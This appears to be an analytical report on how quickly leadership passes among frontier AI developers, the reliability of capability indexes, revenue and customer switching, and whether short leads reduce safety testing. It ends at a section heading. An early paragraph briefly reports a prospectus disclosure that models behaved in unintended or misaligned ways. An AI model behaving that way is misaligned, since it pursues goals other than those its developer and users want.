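# How often the lead changes among frontier AI developers, and what that means for safety investment

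## The developers, the lead and safety investment

Frontier developers are the companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability reached so far. There are few of them because hardly anyone can pay for specialised chips, data centres and research staff on the scale needed. They compete closely, and since early 2024 the lead has often passed from one model to another within weeks. They also decide how carefully to test a model before selling it and how much to spend on preventing the harm it might do.

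Safety investment is the staff, computing capacity and money that a developer devotes to reducing harm from its models, and the delays it accepts for that purpose. The harm can come from users, such as someone who wants help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or from the model itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed the prospectus for its stock-market listing, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026. Mint reported in *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* that the first of the prospectus's 88 risk factors was that Anthropic's models had behaved in unintended or misaligned ways and might do so again. A misaligned model pursues something other than what its developer and users want. There are plausible arguments both for and against the view that quick changes in the lead push developers to spend less on preventing such harm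 or to test less before a launch.

### The companies and their products

Anthropic, founded in 2021, earns its revenue mainly from the Claude models and from applications such as Claude Code, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Its strongest generally available model at the end of 2026 is Claude Fable 5.2. Individuals and firms can subscribe to a plan that includes it, and software developers can also use it through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. API customers pay by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

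OpenAI sells ChatGPT subscriptions and API access in much the same way. It charges the same $8 and $40 for its top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and a quarter of those prices for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind, has more products that can use its models. It offers its Gemini 4 models through an API and in Search, its Workspace office software and the Gemini app, according to Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026). It also sells its own AI chips to outside customers, and Apple will build future models on Gemini, according to Shivam's *AI in 2026* (2026).

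Meta builds the Muse models and claimed in October that one of them, Muse Wonder, matches ChatGPT and Claude (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). xAI makes the Grok models. Its owner, Elon Musk, has made it part of his rocket company, SpaceX, and agreed to buy Cursor, an AI coding platform, for $60 billion. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* treats Meta and SpaceX as having risen back out of the second tier, although a Meta employee told Axios that the company still felt behind.

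The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), Z.ai (GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen). Much of their reputation rests on models that anyone can download and run. A company can still earn money from a model it gives away. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists several sources of revenue: consumer apps, paid access to models, services for businesses and governments, licensing fees, and indirect earnings through cloud computing and advertising. So far, China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. Both China and the United States have open and closed models. Alibaba keeps its Qwen4-Max closed, while Meta and Amazon have each released a model for download.

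Google and SpaceX, which owns Grok, compete with Anthropic but also make money when it grows, so the developers are not in a simple race. Mint noted that Anthropic's prospectus disclosed large contracts, mostly for computing capacity, with SpaceX, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon.

### From training to release

In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits its September flagship to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, which are the main parts of training at any frontier developer.

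In pre-training, a model repeatedly predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data. A program compares each prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the next prediction slightly better. According to Financial Express, Anthropic told investors that training runs may last weeks or months, cost many millions of dollars and still fail. In reinforcement learning, which follows pre-training, the model attempts tasks such as fixing software, a grader scores each attempt, and the program makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely.

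Alignment training uses similar methods to make the model follow its users' intentions and refuse dangerous requests. This is the first point at which safety work uses chips and researchers that could have gone into raising capability. But a model that does what people ask is also a better product, and OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra as the world's most intelligent *and aligned* model. Nobody could say exactly how much of the alignment work was for safety and how much was for sales.

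Staff and outside specialists then test whether the model could help with serious crimes and try to provoke it into misbehaving, which the industry calls red-teaming. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI compared its answers with those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on difficult requests from real use and from human red-teamers. Testing takes staff, computing capacity and, above all, calendar time. The developer earns nothing from a finished model during testing, and if the testers find a serious fault, it has to retrain the model, add a safeguard or accept the risk.

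Some safety costs continue after a model launches. Anthropic runs automated checks on users' questions to Fable 5.2, and in most Claude applications it sends those flagged for cybersecurity to an older model, Opus 4.8, and those flagged for biology to Opus 5. These checks need computing capacity for as long as the model is on sale. They also annoy paying customers when they flag harmless questions. TecAdmin reported that Anthropic promoted Fable 5.2 as blocking about 55% fewer legitimate requests than the previous version.

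A developer can also restrict who gets a model. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* recounts that Anthropic strictly limited distribution of its Claude Mythos Preview from early April 2026, and only later launched Claude Fable 5, a version for general use with stronger limits. In the meantime, Anthropic went without the revenue from customers who were not given access.

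### Terms and examples

A *lead* is the highest score on a stated measure at a stated date. On 17 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 held the lead on the Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests, with GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models. The lead can also depend on test conditions. Fable 5.2 scored 65, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, but only at its maximum effort setting, which lets a model work longest before it answers. At the next setting down, the top models tied at 62, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

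*Lead tenure* is the time a model or a company keeps the lead before another passes it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many tests into one score per model, on a scale that puts OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. ProPakistani reported that in June 2026 Claude Fable 5 reached 161, passing GPT-5.5 Pro at 160. OpenAI had released the GPT-5.5 family in April, according to its study *The demand for frontier intelligence*, so GPT-5.5 Pro's tenure was under three months. If another OpenAI model had passed GPT-5.5 Pro instead, the model's tenure would have ended but the company's would have continued, so a count of models always gives at least as many lead changes as a count of companies. A one-point lead may also not reflect a real difference in capability, because the scores are uncertain. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025,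 a score of 154 with an uncertainty range from about 151.5 to 158.4.

A *capability gap* is how far one developer is ahead of another, measured in index points or months. On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the best closed model 12 points ahead of the best open-weight one, 58 to 46. Epoch AI, using only tests of cybersecurity skill, put the gap between open and closed models at six to seven months. Gaps in points can be compared only within one edition of an index. Artificial Analysis reported that the gap had widened from 3 points to 12, but it was introducing a new edition with different tests at the same time.

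*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb for pre-training is six operations per parameter per token of training data, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Training compute differs from a developer's spending on computing, which also covers research and serving customers.

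An *open-weight model*, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3, is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Once others have downloaded the model, its developer cannot take those copies back or add safeguards to them.

A *system card* is a developer's report on a model's safety tests at release. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and amended it six days later, adding that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in every setting.

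A *safety framework* is a developer's published set of rules on which capabilities require which safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, defines levels of dangerous capability in fields such as cybersecurity and the safeguards each level requires.

### Public models, unreleased models and businesses

Most rankings cover the best public model, because outsiders can test it, but it is not always clear which models count as public. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on the Intelligence Index in June 2026 but was temporarily unavailable. The best available model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 56, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 55. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was therefore five points if Fable 5 is counted and one point if it is not.

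The best unreleased model may be stronger than the best public one, and it may belong to a different company. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have more capable systems in reserve, including some deemed too sensitive for the public. It is hard to know how much this distorts the rankings. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic sells only to verified organisations, is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards. The two scored 75.3% and 74.6% on one test of scientific work, so the restriction hides very little general capability in that case. The same can't be assumed of a model that no outsider has tested. A developer that keeps such a model in reserve has more room for caution than the public rankings suggest, since it can answer a rival's launch whenever it likes.

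The strongest business is the company with the most revenue, the most loyal customers or the best prospect of profit. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its prospectus ties its success in large part to building the most capable models, according to Financial Express. But Sonali Basak, chief investment strategist at iCapital, told Axios that a company can do well without the highest-performing model on the market. If Basak is right, losing the lead on an index should do little harm to a developer's business and put little pressure on its safety budget.

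### Two opposed inferences

If leads are short, one could infer that developers have no slack for safety. Suppose a finished model would lead for eight weeks, until a rival's next launch on a fixed date. Four more weeks of testing would use up half of that lead, and eight weeks would use up all of it. The same four weeks would take less than 4% of a two-year lead. The developer must recover the cost of training in whatever time remains, so a given delay is harder to bear when the lead is short. The delay also recurs with every launch. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 14 OpenAI model launches in 2026 by 18 November, or about one every three weeks.

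The other inference is that short leads give developers less reason to cut corners on safety, because there is less to gain from launching first. Suppose two developers are about to finish equally good models, and whoever launches first will keep the lead until the next generation. If a generation lasts two years, a developer that pauses for four weeks of tests risks losing the lead for two years. If it lasts eight weeks, the developer risks losing the lead for only eight weeks before getting another chance.

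Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The "no slack" argument is based on the share of a lead that a delay consumes, and the "cheap caution" argument is based on the total that a developer can lose. The choice between them depends largely on whether the damage outlasts the lead. Customers who leave for a better model may stay away. A stronger model may also help its owner build the next one sooner, in which case the effect of losing a few weeks would compound.

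Anthropic appears to fear something like this. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus as Anthropic claiming that it will lose to its rivals unless it automates the development of its own models, and refusing to slow down unless the whole industry does. That fits the "no slack" inference. But companies write prospectuses partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they list risks freely, and Mowshowitz himself regards much of this one as boilerplate. The prospectus is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if it had a finished model and a rival was a week from launching.

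Better evidence would be a pattern across many launches. If the "no slack" inference is right, developers should shorten testing when a rival has just launched or is about to, cite competitors explicitly when they loosen safety rules, and give safety a smaller share of staff and computing capacity as gaps narrow. Those who delay should also lose customers permanently. If caution does little commercial harm, developers who held a model back should regain their position with the next one and lose little revenue, and safety spending should not fall in the periods when the lead changes fastest.

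Some of these signs are ambiguous. Testing may get shorter because software now does in a day what took testers a month, which would not reduce safety. A delay may have more to do with a shortage of chips than with caution. A developer with a comfortable lead might use the extra time to work on new products rather than safety, in which case longer leads would not help.

The evidence is uneven. Capability indexes can show when the lead changed, and company filings and market surveys can show whether money followed. Statistical studies and documented cases can help explain why rivals catch up, and therefore whether a developer can regain a lost lead. Economists have made the two inferences precise in formal models, but the results depend on assumptions about what the winner gains and who suffers from a disaster. Laboratory experiments and the history of other industries provide evidence of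 how people behave under competition, but they apply to AI only indirectly. Launch dates, system cards and safety frameworks record what developers did or promised. Spending figures would be the most direct evidence, but developers seldom publish a separate figure for safety.

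## How often the best model changes

Most claims that AI leads are short-lived are based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score for each model. Some changes of lead on the index reflect a large gain in capability and others a difference of a third of a point, so it matters how Epoch AI calculates the score.

### How the index combines many tests

No single test can measure AI progress for long. Epoch AI observes that benchmarks, the standard tests researchers give to models, tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models all score close to 100% and the test no longer separates them. GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but only 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. By August 2025, GPT-5 scored 91% on the competition problems and 27% on FrontierMath, an even harder test.

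To turn such percentages into one scale, Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D, and a slope α, which measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 130 should score about 12%, one at 150 about 88% and one at 160 about 98%. Between 160 and 170 the expected score rises by less than two percentage points, so the benchmark is hardly useful for distinguishing two such models. A benchmark with a difficulty of 160 would be more useful, because the same two models should score 50% and 88% on it. The scores of models tested on both benchmarks show how much harder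 the second one is.

A program then looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the observed scores. A model gains most from doing well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it. Epoch AI compares this method to item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing.

The formula alone does not fix the scale. Expected scores would stay the same if every capability and difficulty rose by ten points, or if they all doubled and every slope halved. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one ECI point means only a twentieth of the distance between those two models. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ and argues that equal steps on such a scale need not be equal steps in capability. This objection doesn't affect who is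 ahead, since stretching a scale doesn't change the order, but it makes a three-point lead in 2024 hard to compare with one in 2026.

A single score also makes sense only if models that are good at one kind of task tend to be good at others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same field and 0.68 for pairs in different fields. These correlations are high enough to justify a single score, but the model that ranks first overall can still be well behind on a particular kind of work.

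### Seventeen changes of model

Epoch AI counted a new leader whenever a model scored above every earlier one, and measured the days until the next leader's release (*The Epoch Brief*, 8 July 2026). GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. Starting with Claude 3 Opus, 17 models led up to June 2026, with a median tenure of about seven weeks. The longest tenures after GPT-4's were 98 days for OpenAI's o1, 96 for o1-mini and 84 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

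The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* suggests that GPT-4 was an outlier that rivals needed a year to match, and that competition has since become much fiercer. Faster progress could also explain shorter leads, even if competitors haven't drawn closer together. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 6 points a year among ordinary models. It has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If a developer three points ahead stops improving, rivals need six months to catch up at 6 points a year, but only about eleven weeks at 14.

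Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026 adds Claude Fable 5 to the list of leaders but ends just before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. The Intelligence Index partly covers the rest of the year. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first and GPT-6 Astra second on 4 September, and their successors, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, held the same places on 17 November, although another model may have led in between. Fable 5.2 was still Anthropic's strongest generally available model at the end of the year.

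### The same table counted by company

The Decoder wrote that the lead had "changed hands" 17 times, but often OpenAI was only replacing its own model. The following table groups the leaders in Epoch AI's September data by company, starting with the day Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4.

| Company | In the lead from | Leading models | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 40 |
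| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | o1-mini, o1 | 194 |
| Google | 25 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 216 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | 180 |
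| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 84, up to 1 September |

OpenAI led on 662 of the 915 days (72%), Anthropic on 208 (23%) and Google on 45 (5%). The date for Gemini 2.5 Pro is uncertain. The September table gives 31 March 2025, but the 98 days that Epoch AI credited to o1 imply 25 March. Using the later date would move six days from Google to OpenAI.

The leading company changed nine times, or ten if GPT-6 Astra, launched on 3 September, passed Anthropic's best model. The other eight times the best model changed, one OpenAI model replaced another. The median time in the lead was 12 weeks for a company and about seven weeks for a model. OpenAI's three longest periods in the lead cover nearly two thirds of the total time.

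This weakens the argument that short leads leave no slack for safety. Four extra weeks of testing would use up more than half of a typical model's time in first place but only a third of a typical company's. The slack was sometimes much larger. If OpenAI had released nothing after GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February 2026, it would still have been first on the index until Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, 16 weeks later. OpenAI could not have known that in advance. Claude Opus 4.7 came within 0.3 points of GPT-5.3 Codex in April, and a company that expects to lose its lead next week will feel hurried even if the lead turns out to last for months.

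### How much of the ranking is noise

Epoch AI refits the whole index when it adds benchmarks and models, which slightly changes the scores of old models. This has reversed the order of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Fable 5 was a point ahead in ProPakistani's figures from June. GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 161.29 to 161.00 in the table that accompanies Epoch AI's count of 17 leaders, so Fable 5 never takes the lead in that count. In the September table, Fable 5 is ahead again, by 162.48 to 161.71.

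Both differences are much smaller than the uncertainty. In September, Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals were 159.3 to 165.8 for Fable 5 and 159.0 to 164.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro. If the errors were independent and roughly bell-shaped, the chance that Fable 5 was the stronger model on this scale would be only about 61%. That figure is a rough guide because the two models took many of the same tests, so their errors are probably not independent.

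If Fable 5 had never led, the last change in the leading company would disappear and OpenAI's share would rise from 72% to about 82%. OpenAI would have led continuously from December 2025 to the end of the table, though by September its margin over Anthropic's next-best model, Claude Opus 5, would have been 0.12 points.

Other changes of lead are just as doubtful. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's year in the lead by scoring 0.3 points higher. GPT-5 Pro passed GPT-5 by 0.3, and o3-pro passed o3 by 0.5. The new leader's range lies entirely above the old leader's in only two of the 17 changes, the arrivals of o1-mini and o1. More than two changes may have been real, because overlapping ranges don't prove that two models are equal. Epoch AI expects that counting only statistically significant changes would moderately lengthen several tenures. It also warns that the series applies today's estimates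 to past launches, so observers at the time may have seen a different leader.

Epoch AI has since switched the ECI to a Bayesian model. According to Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, the new method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models, which are needed to settle a dispute over the lead. But Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, points to a weakness that matters most for the highest-scoring models.

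The function σ approaches 100% but never reaches it, so a perfect score would imply infinite capability. Clipping avoids this by replacing 100% with a slightly lower score, such as 99% or 99.9%. On the invented benchmark with a slope of 0.2, a score of 99% puts a model 23 points above the benchmark's difficulty and 99.9% puts it 34.5 points above, so the choice between them moves the estimate from that benchmark by more than 11 points. Results from other benchmarks would reduce the effect, but the strongest models are most likely to get perfect scores, and the gap between first and second place is often less than a point.

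### Why equal rivals keep swapping places

Changes of lead would be hard to interpret even if they were measured perfectly, because developers release their models at different times. Suppose developers A and B are equally good and both improve by 15 points a year, close to the measured trend. Each releases a model every four months, and B's releases come two months after A's.

In January, A releases a model that scores 160. By March, both developers can build a model that is 15 × 2/12 = 2.5 points better, so B's new model scores 162.5 and takes the lead. A's next model scores 165 in May, and B's scores 167.5 in July. The lead changes six times a year, and each new model leads by 2.5 points, although both developers can build equally good models at any given time.

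If A is instead one month ahead, each of its models scores 1.25 points more. A then leads by 3.75 points after each of its launches, and B leads by 1.25 points after each of its own. The lead still changes six times a year, and B stops taking it only when A's advantage reaches two months of progress. Six changes a year could therefore mean that the two developers are level or that A is nearly two months ahead.

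A developer can also gain time in the lead by launching more often. If each new model takes the lead, and A releases one every two months while B releases one every four, halfway between two of A's launches, A leads for three quarters of the year with no advantage in skill. OpenAI made 12 of the 17 leading models in the September table, so frequent launches may explain part of its 72%. Removing its "Pro" versions, which use more computing power on each answer, would not change the periods in the company table, because OpenAI's standard models would have led at those times too, although twice by a quarter of a point or less.

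The size of the gap is more informative than the number of changes. OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic from December 2025 to June 2026, so a count by company shows no changes in that period. But OpenAI's lead was 1.2 points on 5 February and 5.8 points on 23 April. At 14 points a year, those leads are equivalent to one month and five months. That difference would matter a great deal to a developer deciding whether to spend another month on testing.

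Since February 2024, no company has stayed in front for longer than 216 days, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each returned to the lead after losing it. This supports the view that a delay does a company little harm. But no other company has ever led this index, including Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers, and none of the 17 leading models was open-weight.

### Other rankings, other leaders

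In June 2026, Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis disagreed about which company had the best model. Epoch AI ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro just above Fable 5, while Artificial Analysis put Fable 5 five points above the standard GPT-5.5. The difference between Pro and the standard version could explain part of this. But the two organisations also disagreed when they compared the same two models, with Artificial Analysis putting Claude Opus 4.8 one point above the standard GPT-5.5 and Epoch AI putting it slightly below.

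The rankings disagree more further down. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis ranked Meta third among developers and Google seventh. Ranking developers by their best model in Epoch AI's data from three days earlier puts Google fourth and Meta eighth, although only two points separate them. Models launched in the second half of August may explain some of the difference, since the latest model in Epoch AI's table dates from 13 August.

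Differences like these are unsurprising, because the two organisations use different tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes one test in which a model must find the cause of a failure in a computer system from a snapshot of its state, and another in which it must write a short program that produces a video. Google's Gemini 4 Argon picks the better video in each pair, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades answers to medical questions. AI judges make it practical to grade thousands of open-ended answers, but a judge may favour work that resembles its own, and both of these judges come from companies in the ranking.

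Artificial Analysis also changed its grading in September. It fixed a coding test so that slow but correct programs no longer counted as failures, and it reset the scale for two tests that rate models against each other. These changes look like improvements, but they could make a model rise or fall even if the model itself hadn't changed.

The website Arena ranks models by human preference instead. A visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings similar to Elo ratings in chess, where a difference in rating corresponds to a chance of winning. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* accepts that such ratings are meaningful but argues that they don't translate into anything beyond beating others. Under the usual chess formula, a model rated ten points above another should beat it about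 51.4% of the time. Few users would notice that advantage, though it is enough for first place. Voters may also reward an answer for its style or confidence when they can't check whether it is right.

The most widely applicable criticism is that benchmarks and models influence each other. Test designers look for problems that current models fail, and developers train their next models to do better on those kinds of problems. *General capability* suggests that such effects could make progress appear to accelerate on several measures at once. If so, agreement between rankings is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rankings may share the same distortion.

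### Models that outsiders cannot test

Public rankings also leave out unreleased models. The table behind Epoch AI's count of 17 leaders lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview as unreleased, with no score for either.

Developers can test their own unreleased models, but the results may not be comparable with scores on the public scale. *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the organisation, describes an internal version of the ECI at Anthropic that covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal and public data, so Anthropic's internal scores can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's.

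Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a restricted release about nine weeks before it launched Fable 5. If Mythos Preview was already as capable as Fable 5, Anthropic had the better model for those nine weeks, and about seven percentage points of OpenAI's share of the lead should go to Anthropic. This correction is hypothetical, since OpenAI may also have had a stronger model that it had not released. A smaller error overstates Anthropic's share. Epoch AI measures a tenure from one release to the next, so the 84 days it gives Fable 5 include the time in June when the model was unavailable.

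Because the rankings date a lead from release, they also understate the capability of developers that test their models for longer before releasing them. If scores rise by 15 points a year, a developer that spends two extra months testing a finished model will look 2.5 points worse in the meantime than an equally capable rival that releases at once.

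## Revenue, customers and prices

Losing first place on an index does a developer little harm if its customers stay. Fast-growing companies usually report a *run rate*, which is the revenue of a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year. The following table gives Anthropic's run rates, calculated by multiplying each quarter's revenue by four.

| Period | Revenue | Run rate | Kind of figure |
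|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | $0.39 billion | Filing |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $4.59 billion | Filing |
| January to March 2026 | $4.73 billion | $18.9 billion | Calculated from filing |
| Late April 2026 | – | $30 billion | Press report, origin not given |
| April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | $46.2 billion | Filing |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | $67.8 billion | Amended filing |

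The annual figures come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, the second quarter from Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, the third quarter from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and the April run rate from Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*. Anthropic left its own run-rate figure blank in the October filing.

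OpenAI plans to delay its listing until 2027, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, so it has not had to publish comparable accounts. Other signs suggest that Anthropic overtook it in the spring of 2026. Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers in April, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, above OpenAI for the first time. Anthropic made a small operating profit in the second quarter while OpenAI's losses deepened, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*.

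### The company to beat

Developers' reputations changed about as fast as their index positions. According to Axios, OpenAI looked unstoppable in the autumn of 2025, until Google's Gemini models outperformed its own and Google took some of its consumer business. By spring, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue from businesses, helped by its popular coding tool, Claude Code. By the end of April, OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, and its coding tool, Codex, was quickly catching up. That same week, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed internal targets for revenue and users a few months earlier.

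But business success did not follow the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI led the index from December 2025 to June 2026, the period in which Anthropic overtook it among businesses. Anthropic took the lead on the index in June, and its quarterly revenue growth then fell from 145% to 47%. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to models that users found worse in practice. He says people disliked three successive versions of Claude Opus, Fable had problems over data retention, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that demand is weaker in summer. If he is right, customers respond to quality, but the index doesn't measure quality as they experience it. Even at 47% growth a quarter, revenue would more than quadruple in a year.

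In August 2026, xAI and Meta gained on the leaders in performance and price. Axios reported that Grok 4.6 scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index, just behind Claude Fable 5. Meta's new models were competitive at a much lower cost, and one of them, Muse Glimmer, was small enough to run on a laptop. These results are evidence of better products, but they don't show that customers switched. John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, did not think either company had caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic.

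### Why customers stay or switch

Switching is easiest for a firm that buys models through a cloud service. Amazon's Bedrock, for example, offers models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a customer can send the same request to another model without finding a new supplier. Technology executives at several Wall Street banks told Axios that they were focusing on giving employees several models. Managers at other large firms said that their IT teams avoided long commitments to any one model. Anthropic warned in its draft prospectus that many of its large clients were not bound by long-term contracts.

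Price is another reason to switch. A consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, called the risk that businesses would move to cheaper models "existential". Yeni Şafak reported that Moonshot sold Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Opus by 20% in September.

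The cost of a task depends not only on the price per token but also on how many tokens the model uses and how often it succeeds. Suppose one model costs $40 per million tokens, uses 50,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time. Each success costs about $2.22. A second model costs $20 per million tokens but uses 80,000 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, so each success costs about $2.67, not counting the time spent checking failures. A model with a lower token price therefore saves the most on easy tasks, where it rarely fails.

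Customers of Vercel, a platform for software developers, may be dividing their work in this way. Open-weight models processed 13% of Vercel's text traffic in April 2026 and more than half in August, yet nearly two thirds of the spending still went to Anthropic. Many customers seem to have moved cheap, high-volume work to open models while still using Claude for the rest. If so, an AI developer could lose much of its traffic and still keep most of its revenue.

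Tools and habit make switching harder. A programmer who uses Claude Code learns its commands, connects it to the company's software and finds out which mistakes to look for. Changing to Codex means doing much of this again. But such tools can win customers from a rival, and Codex's rapid gains suggest that programmers were willing to try something new.

Anthropic's revenue growth from existing customers can hide many departures if a few customers increase their spending fast enough. Kahawatungu reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026, which means that a group of customers spent nine times as much as the same group had a year before. If ten customers each spend $1 million, eight leave and the other two increase their spending to $45 million each, retention is still 900%. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* cites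 the growing number of customers who spend over $1 million a year as a sign of "genuine stickiness". That number doubled to more than 1,000 between February and early April, which shows how quickly Anthropic attracted large customers but not how many would stay through a period with a weaker model.

The risk is greater because a few customers provide a large share of revenue. Financial Express reported that five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8 billion. If one of them moved half its work to another model, Anthropic could lose more revenue than it would from thousands of individual cancellations.

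### What a delay would cost

Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter, according to Yeni Şafak. This could mean that customers leave a developer whose newest model is old, which would make delays expensive. It could also mean that customers move to each new version when it appears, but would have kept paying for the previous one if the release had come a month later. A developer that replaces its models every three months would earn nearly all its revenue from new models even if no customer ever considered leaving.

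Anthropic's revenue growth of 47% a quarter is about 3% a week. If delaying a new model by four weeks delayed all of that growth by four weeks, revenue would be roughly 11% lower than otherwise, or about $1.9 billion lower in a quarter like the third. Unless customers left for a rival during the delay and never came back, the actual loss would probably be smaller, because some growth comes from new uses of existing models.

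Anthropic could afford that. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal. But it had also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months, slightly more than the third quarter's run rate. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warned investors that slower growth could leave it short of cash, because customers pay according to use but many infrastructure costs are fixed. Anthropic could therefore easily absorb a delay of a few weeks, but a long period without growth would be much more dangerous.

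Anthropic also told investors that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors that accept fewer constraints. Its shareholders have limited power to object. The co-founders control 50.1% of the ordinary vote, and a trust with no financial interest in the company elects most of the directors. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. After the listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The voting arrangements make that promise easier to keep if investors object, but they don't help if customers leave.

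### Is frontier AI a natural monopoly?

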